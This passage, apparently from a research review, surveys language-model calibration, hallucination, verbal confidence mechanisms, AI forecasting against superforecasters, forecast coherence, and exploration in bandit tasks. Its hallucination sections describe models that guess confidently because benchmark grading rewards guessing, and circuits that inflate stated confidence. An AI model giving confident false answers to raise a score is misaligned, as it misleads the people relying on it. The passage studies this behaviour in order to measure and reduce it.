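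Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, each built on the one before. The second version added training to imitate example answers, which uses log loss. The third added direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. Because the versions were related in this way, the comparison suggests that the miscalibration came from the type of training rather than from differences between unrelated models.

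Post-training can also make answers depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on paraphrased questions, and the chat model's answers varied more between paraphrases. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases, and combining its answers to several barely improved its calibration.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

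A model with no information about someone's birthday can give each date a probability of 1 in 365. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. A reader who sees only one sampled date cannot tell whether the model guessed it or had learned it.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They test the classifier on a mixture that is half true statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half random false ones. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

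Rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. For unknown birthdays, the classifier can do no better than guess, so its error rate is one half. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, and if δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the example.

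A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly. For facts with no pattern, the theory recovers an earlier lower bound on the error rate, based on the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading benchmarks discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

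"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the main benchmarks should stop penalizing "I don't know", because adding a few tests for false statements would have too little influence. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50% if a wrong answer loses one point, or above 75% if it loses three.

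Experiments confirm that changing the reward changes how often a model declines to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that scores "I don't know" as highly as a right answer. After training with it, the open model Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia dataset, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to 27%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

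That reward alone would favor declining every question, since even an answer that is 99% likely to be right has a lower expected reward than "I don't know". The model still answered 45% of the questions, so something else in the training must have limited the effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for declining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

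These experiments support the claim that rewards affect guessing, but they do not test whether false answers persist because developers optimize their models for leaderboards that reward guessing.

### Current models on a test that penalizes wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as neither. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67, although the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

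Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and, based on its net score, about 12% incorrectly. It declines or only partly answers the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on an earlier version of the leaderboard. These figures imply that it answered 24% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered 9%. The question sets may differ, but the newer model seems to have improved mainly by knowing more answers rather than by declining more often.

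Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model with about a billion weights once had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models this small know relatively few facts, so they probably achieve low rates by declining to answer most questions.

The hallucination rate also does not measure calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer to every question. Its net score is 20 if it answers them all and 0 if it declines them all. Answering them all also gives it a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declines a question that it would get wrong.

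### Verbal confidence in small models

Small post-trained models often state almost the same high confidence for every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model was right 57.2% of the time but stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). The entropy of the first token's probabilities distinguished them better (AUROC 0.701), and probes of the model's activations scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token.

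Cacioli then tried to train the model to state more useful numbers. The model answered each of 2,000 other trivia questions ten times, and its target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The first, preregistered version of the experiment used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

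In a second version, which Cacioli had not planned in advance, the model trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. However, the model had learned to state almost only 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%, so its calibration error was still about 0.18. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

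Cacioli describes the training as compressing the agreement among ten samples into one statement, and reports that this agreement has an AUROC of 0.999. But the agreement is measured by counting right answers, which requires an answer key. The 0.999 mainly shows that this model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, not that agreement alone identifies the right answers.

Another approach is to reward the model with a proper scoring rule. Cacioli mentions ConfTuner, a 2025 method that trains verbal confidence with a penalty like the Brier score. If this penalty is used alone and the model also chooses its answers, the model could avoid the penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

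Adding one point for a right answer closes this loophole. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.64 on average, while one that is 60% likely scores 0.36. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward one stated percentage over another.

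### How a model computes the number it states

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence only when asked, or evaluates each answer automatically and retrieves the result later. Kumaran also led the steering experiment that made this model decline more questions.

The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then instructions for rating confidence. Positions in this kind of transformer cannot use later tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating. The model must have made any evaluation stored there without being asked to.

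Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the largest effects were in layers 30 to 35. Adding either direction at the token right after the line break had no effect on the rating.

The researchers also replaced the line break's activations on a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence question. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not lower the rating, so the activations carried more than the content of a particular answer.

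In a further test, the researchers blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21%.

These causal experiments support the view that the model evaluates its answer before it is asked for a rating. However, the blocking left most ratings intact, so the model must also use other routes. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route, though not the only one, but the blocking effects alone are too small to establish that. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning also carried the information.

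Kumaran and colleagues also used probes to study what the stored signal contains, though this evidence comes only from decoding. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. They conclude that the model's evaluation of its answer reflects more than how probable its words were. But stated confidence was not a more accurate guide to whether answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

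### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the network

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, in the base version of Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

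The researchers then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They concluded that the network probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If two activations in a network always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will have perpendicular weights but identical outputs. Miao and Ungar also got a different result when they computed the two directions by subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values. Those directions had a similarity of up to 0.26.

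That figure comes from prompts that asked the model only to rate its confidence. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar interpret the drop as a sign that reasoning interferes with the confidence signal. However, the comparison is correlational and does not show which part of the combined task caused the change.

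Their steering experiments showed that the stated-confidence direction has a causal effect on Llama's confidence. Pushing the model one way along this direction lowered its average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 86%. Directions taken from base models also worked in the post-trained versions. But the method found the direction by comparing prompts that told the model to be more or less confident, so the direction may partly control how confident the model tries to sound.

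They also combined the two signals by using a probe to estimate accuracy and steering the stated number to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The probe was trained on an answer key, so the model had outside help in translating its activations into a probability.

### Circuits that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. They studied post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. After a model confidently gave a wrong answer, they replaced that answer with the right one in the transcript and asked the model to rate its confidence again. They kept the cases in which confidence fell sharply, then traced which connections in the network accounted for the drop.

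Most of the signal passed through a small part of each network, mainly in the middle and later layers. The analysis covered about 528,000 connections in Qwen and 693,000 in Llama. Removing the 3,000 most important ones from each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones. This is causal evidence about the selected cases, which may not represent all confident errors.

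The researchers then changed the ten most important components and tested the models on all of PopQA. They either replaced each component's activation with an average or steered it away from overconfidence. The table gives the steering strength with the lowest Brier score.

| Model | Intervention | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Replace with average | 0.295 | 0.244 |
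| Qwen2.5-3B | Steer | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Replace with average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steer | 0.063 | 0.146 |

Both interventions made the models much less overconfident. For Llama, replacing the activations gave almost perfect calibration but a worse Brier score than steering. Its stated confidence must therefore have been less informative about which answers were right. A model that gets 20% of its answers right and always states 20% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama may have come close to doing this, since replacing an activation with an average removes any information specific to the question.

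### Whether models know more than they say

Miao and Ungar argue that models contain the information needed for accurate confidence statements but fail to use it. For small models, good evidence supports this even without probes. Gemma 3 4B's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.701 and 0.554. For Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding AUROCs were much closer, at 0.75 and 0.71.

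There is less evidence that activations contain much more information about whether an answer is right than all of a model's outputs combined. Liang and colleagues found that for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a predictor based on the meanings of 20 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.922. Adding token probabilities and residual stream activations raised it to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. Reading each attention head and MLP layer separately, instead of their running total in the residual stream, added almost nothing.

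The results also suggest that post-training affects the outputs more than the activations. On the trivia questions discussed earlier, adding activations to the outputs raised the AUROC by 0.024 for the post-trained Qwen model but by only 0.004 for its base version. However, the gain was also small (0.005) for the Llama model, which was post-trained too. These gains come from decoding, so they do not show whether the models use the extra information.

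In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) read a model's confidence from its activations without training a probe. They asked the model to rate its answer from 0 to 9, converted the activations of several late layers into scores for the ten digits, and averaged those scores across layers. They then turned the averaged scores into probabilities and used the probability-weighted average of the digits as the rating, instead of the most likely digit. The table compares this method with the best result from four others, averaged over three question sets.

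| Model | Calibration error, best other method | Calibration error, layer averaging | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, layer averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.126 | 0.032 | 0.605 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.140 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.578 | 0.648 |

Calibration improved much more than discrimination did. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, most of the benefit came from making confidence estimates less extreme rather than from identifying wrong answers better. Xiao and colleagues tuned the method's settings on examples from the same question sets, which may have helped its calibration.

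Probes have a further advantage over the model because they learn from hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong. They may therefore rely on recognizing topics that are usually hard, which would help explain why Farquhar and colleagues' probe did worse on new question sets. Cacioli's trained model showed a similar weakness. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions but only 0.616 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test it had not trained on.

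The mechanisms behind stated confidence seem to transfer better. A steering direction that Miao and Ungar found using mathematics problems could lower Llama's average confidence on trivia from 24% to 6% or raise it to 77%, though it had much less effect on Qwen. Zhao and colleagues found that at least eight of the ten most important components in each model were the same across question sets. But these results only concern what makes a model state high or low confidence. A model could use the same mechanism on every subject and still state high confidence in wrong answers or low confidence in right ones.

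## Language models forecasting real events

A language model cannot have read the result of a future election in training, whereas it may have read the answer to a trivia question. Most questions about the future also lack a formal model. For example, there is no agreed prior or likelihood for "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A forecaster has to weigh scattered evidence and commit to a number.

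### From news search to a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots. For its own simple bots, a news service collects recent articles, and a language model reads a summary of them along with the question and the rules for deciding the outcome. The model then writes how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no", one that leads to "yes", and finally its forecast as a percentage. The prompt includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

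Other systems search repeatedly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that takes up to ten steps. At each step, the model updates a short record of its probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy calls this record a belief state, although it is text containing one probability rather than a distribution over hidden states.

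One test question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five independent runs, the model estimated the probability without using an equation. It started at 50%, lowered its estimate to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 65% after finding that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. Several more searches did not change the estimate. In its final step, the model considered that WorldAtlas used static map images, which take years to update, and submitted 28%. The site did not make the change in time.

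### Averaging, recalibration and an explicit Bayes' rule

The five runs gave an average forecast of 57%, which has a Brier penalty of 0.32, while the separate runs had an average penalty of about 0.36. With squared error, the penalty for an average forecast is never higher than the average penalty of the individual forecasts. The run that forecast 28% did much better than the average forecast, but nobody could have known in advance which run to trust.

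Many systems also recalibrate their forecasts with Platt scaling, which converts each probability to log odds, multiplies by one constant and adds another. Engineers fit the constants to past outcomes. With a multiplier of 1.5 and an added constant of zero, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus and outside research, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Murphy found no clear overall gain from the method with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

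Averaging and Platt scaling are formal probability methods that engineers apply outside the model. The model still gets from evidence to a first number informally, and Murphy tried to make that step formal too. For each batch of search results, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would look if the answer were yes, and then if it were no. The program added 0.5 to each rating and treated the ratio of the two as a likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 2.43, which raises a probability of 50% to 71%.

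Multiplying the ratios overcounts evidence when several articles repeat the same report, much as MYCIN's combining rule did. Murphy therefore weakened each ratio by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.35, the same ratings raise a probability of 50% to only 58%.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117. The model's own informal updates scored 0.088 on the same evidence, and the starting forecasts, which were market prices or 50%, scored 0.136. Murphy chose the power that worked best on these same questions, which gave the explicit method an advantage. One version did best with a power of zero, which ignores the evidence. The ratings were only substitutes for likelihoods, so these results do not count against Bayes' rule itself. They show that applying the rule doesn't help much when nobody can supply good numbers for it.

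### Keeping the answers out of reach

Researchers can save time by backtesting, which means asking about past events as if they had not happened yet. The danger is leakage, where the answer reaches the model through its training or searches. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that controlling the search tools cannot remove what a model learned in training, so the forecast date has to fall after the model's training ends. The publication date of the evidence also matters, because a quarter may be over on the forecast date while the estimate of its economic growth is still unpublished.

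Murphy used models whose stated training cutoffs came before the questions, filtered searches by date, had a second model screen the results, and blocked websites that would show the outcomes. An audit still flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that remained. Even a low rate can matter because a single page may reveal the answer.

Live questions avoid the problem because their outcomes have not happened yet when the forecaster answers, but this delays the results. A new system takes 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live benchmark.

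### Results against crowds and superforecasters

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, July 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench combines questions from prediction platforms with questions generated from data such as stock prices. Its Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty, so always forecasting 50% scores about 50. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, superforecasters scored 69.3 that month and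 the company's own model 67.7. Ignoring the adjustment, these scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the AI systems, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. *The copier line*, an independent analysis, notes that the superforecasters' 57 resolved platform questions together count as much as their 521 data questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* relays the sound objection that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

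Systems can also start from the probability implied by the market price of a bet on the event. Murphy's system did this, and on platform questions its Brier Index was only 2.3 points higher than that of the prices alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments give a cleaner comparison, because bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same period and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the top ten bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. It compared the two teams using a score based on log loss, where zero means they did equally well. The table uses figures from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

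| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Averaging more forecasts did not always help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots pulled the combined forecast away from the best bots' forecasts.

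Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with human participants. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville works with a company that enters bots, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Language models can also improve forecasts that are more accurate than their own. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared forecasts on 4,974 questions. Recalibrated outside forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757 and the best single language model had 0.0946, but a statistical combination of the two kinds of forecast reached 0.0732.

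In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but describes weaknesses on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if one party won an election. The institute is now studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also uses simulated worlds.

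Alexander adds that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's examples include the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single surprise is compatible with good calibration, but repeated errors in the same direction are not.

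### Coherence and sure-loss bets

A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its negation are incoherent. As in the betting argument for the probability axioms, a forecaster that buys bets at those prices would pay $110 in total for two tickets, one that pays $100 if the event happens and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Only one ticket pays, so the forecaster loses $10 either way.

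A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, whatever happens. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, explained in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), states that forecasts are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Researchers can therefore test coherence without waiting for outcomes. The test alone doesn't measure accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

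In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of stakes, where a bet's stake is the amount its ticket pays if it wins. The forecaster in the example loses $10 on $200 of stakes, or 0.05 per dollar. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, since lowering both probabilities by five points, to 55% and 45%, removes the contradiction.

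Researchers gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked which of four ranges the next day's return would fall into. They asked each of 14 questions in a separate session. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. Suppose these probabilities are the dollar prices of tickets that pay $1 if the return falls in the stated range. Buying a ticket on each of the two ranges and selling one on the combined range would then earn a sure profit of 3.34 cents on $3 of stakes, or about 1.1 cents per dollar.

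That model was the most coherent of the 15, with an average sure profit of 0.002. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, about four times as much as the forecaster in the example.

The size of gpt-oss-120b's contradictions depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. The contradictions almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions into one prompt, but could become ten times as large when they added irrelevant remarks. The most damaging remark was that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", whatever the event. The model seems able to produce coherent forecasts when the questions appear together, but separate sessions do not draw on one fixed distribution. Averaging repeated answers helped little because 95% of the answers were identical each time.

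### Whether coherence goes with accuracy

In Andrews and Sarkar's test, more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have seen the relevant stock prices in training. Andrews reports that an earlier study by Daniel Paleka and colleagues also found consistency predicted accuracy. This link may exist simply because more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate.

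*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to forecast events using their outcomes, without rewarding coherence. Sure-loss violations, in which betting according to the model's forecasts would guarantee a loss, fell by 15% overall. They fell by 75% on questions that joined two events with "and", but rose by 46% on questions about an event and its negation.

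Correcting contradictory forecasts can guarantee a lower total error. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it will not. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.25, which add up to 0.41. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% lowers the total to 0.405. If the event does not happen, the same change lowers the total from 0.61 to 0.605. The improvement is only 0.0025 per forecast in either case, and it is guaranteed only for the total. If the event happens, the original 60% was more accurate than the corrected 55%.

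Making a model's probabilities coherent is not guaranteed to improve other measures of accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, without further training, on 206 pairs of claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, where making the answers agree could make both wrong. The paper also trained a model against a trader that looked for sure profits, an idea similar to logical induction. This removed the contradictions and raised factual accuracy from 83.2% to 84.8%.

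### Revising forecasts when news arrives

Bayes' rule also constrains how forecasts change. After three heads from the coin drawer, the bent coin has a probability of 59.3%. Another head, which has a 73.7% chance, would raise this to 72.4%, and a tail would lower it to 22.6%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is again 59.3%, so before the toss a Bayesian cannot expect the forecast to rise or fall on average. This is called the martingale property, and it can be used to test a forecaster even when nobody knows the right forecast. If high forecasts tend to rise further, the forecaster is holding too strongly to its first view, and if they tend to fall back, it is overreacting to news. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to models' forecasts on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket.

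The property also limits total movement. On average, the sum of a Bayesian's squared revisions equals the fall in p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. In the WorldAtlas run, the squared revisions added up to 0.70, while p(1 − p) fell by only 0.05. One run can't establish overreaction, because the equality holds only on average and Murphy picked this run as an illustration.

Studies disagree about whether language models update their forecasts too little or too much. *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information* (2025) found that models moved in the right direction after new information, but usually by too little compared with human forecasters. In a 2026 benchmark called FutureSim, models read three months of real news in chronological order while forecasting 330 questions. They mostly kept their first guesses, according to Mentat's *The forecast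 that won't update*. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models overreacted to new data in biochemistry tasks. That study used a second language model to infer the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which may have added errors.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating in games was roughly Bayesian but got worse as the interaction went on. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models before post-training and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem. None of these studies supports applying a single correction to models' updates, such as doubling every revision.

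### What accurate but incoherent forecasts would show

A system that forecasts as well as the best humans while contradicting itself would show that good forecasting does not require one consistent probability distribution behind the answers. Current evidence comes close, but does not show both in the same system. Andrews and Sarkar tested language models without search, while the systems that match superforecasters add search, averaging and often recalibration. Andrews and Sarkar also note that people are incoherent, so matching human experts does not require perfect coherence.

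One reply is that incoherent forecasts can be exploited. A company that let a model quote prices could lose money to customers who knew nothing about the events. The risk depends on the size of the contradictions. A sure profit of 0.2 cents per dollar of stakes might not cover trading costs, but 20 cents would. An opponent who can choose the questions and add misleading remarks could also enlarge the contradictions, much as Go players sought out positions that KataGo misjudged.

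The other reply is that incoherence is a sign of error, because some coherent set of forecasts would have scored better whatever happened. That is true, but the guaranteed gain can be small. In the 60% and 50% example it was 0.0025 per forecast, while the most and least accurate models in Andrews and Sarkar's test differed by 0.019. A forecaster who removes every contradiction may still know too little about the events. Coherence checks are more useful as a warning, because they can show, before any outcome is known, that at least one forecast in a set should be reconsidered.

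## Language-model agents choosing when to explore and when to act

An agent must decide whether to act now or learn more first, whereas a forecaster only has to state a probability. A coding agent can run a test before submitting a change, and a research agent can try an unfamiliar compound instead of another variant of the best one so far. An agent may choose badly because it has no information about its own uncertainty, or because it doesn't use the information it has.

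### Greedy choices and the knowing–doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandit games described in text. Each prompt listed the colored buttons and past payoffs, and the model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried an average of only 6.5 when they reasoned in writing first, and all three sizes tried about 2.5 when they didn't. The models mostly settled on the best button they had found so far.

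The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard rule called the upper confidence bound (UCB). The rule adds a bonus to each button's average payoff, larger for buttons the player has pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total. It always prefers a button the player has never pressed. If green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and the player has never pressed yellow, UCB picks yellow, while a greedy player picks red.

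The model's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet when the calculation was right, the model pressed the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one only 21% (the paper's introduction gives the greedy figure as 64%). Researchers call this the knowing–doing gap. By the paper's definitions, the greedy and right buttons can differ only while some button remains untried, so the model's main failure was not trying new buttons. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB.

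*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that part of the gap arises because models cannot choose at random in the proportions they have calculated. That could harm a model using Thompson sampling, but it does not explain this result, because UCB usually selects a single arm. Smaller models often fail earlier, when calculating which arm to choose. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B calculated the right arm on only 13.7% of steps in a similar test with three arms.

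Training a model to reason can narrow the gap between recognizing that it needs a tool and calling one. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that always required an outside tool. One version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed a tool but did not call one. The rate of such cases was 42.6 percentage points higher than that of the opposite mismatch, in which the model called a tool after judging that it did not need one. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points.

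### Rigid play and misleading labels

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. When both planets held gold 25% of the time, people divided their visits about evenly. At the least random setting, the models visited the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games.

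This rigidity did not reduce the amount of gold the models found, because the planets were equally good. When one planet gave gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, each model found gold about 73 or 74 times at its best setting, close to the expected maximum of 75. But the models almost always tried the better planet first. The experiment did not include the harder case, in which a rigid player starts with the worse planet and gets lucky once or twice. Making the models' answers more random was no substitute for exploration, and at the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time.

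Option names also affect exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options that always paid 75, 50 or 25 points, so one try was enough to learn an option's value. The labels were either correct ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), the same words with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped, or random strings. The table shows regret in a clothes-recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which ignores labels, scored 0.15.

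| Model | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

With swapped labels, OLMo chose the worst option every time. With random strings as labels, its regret was close to the 0.50 expected from picking one option at random and never trying another. The rank labels mostly did not mislead Gemini, but its regret was 0.56 when more descriptive labels were misleading.

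A Bayesian who was certain that "Highest" meant highest would make the same mistake, and labels in ordinary text usually are informative. But the models relied on the labels so completely that they did not try the other options, although trying each one once would have shown which was best for the rest of the game. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored more when all the payoffs were negative, even though the differences between options were the same. Each condition had only ten runs.

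### Gathering evidence and weighing it

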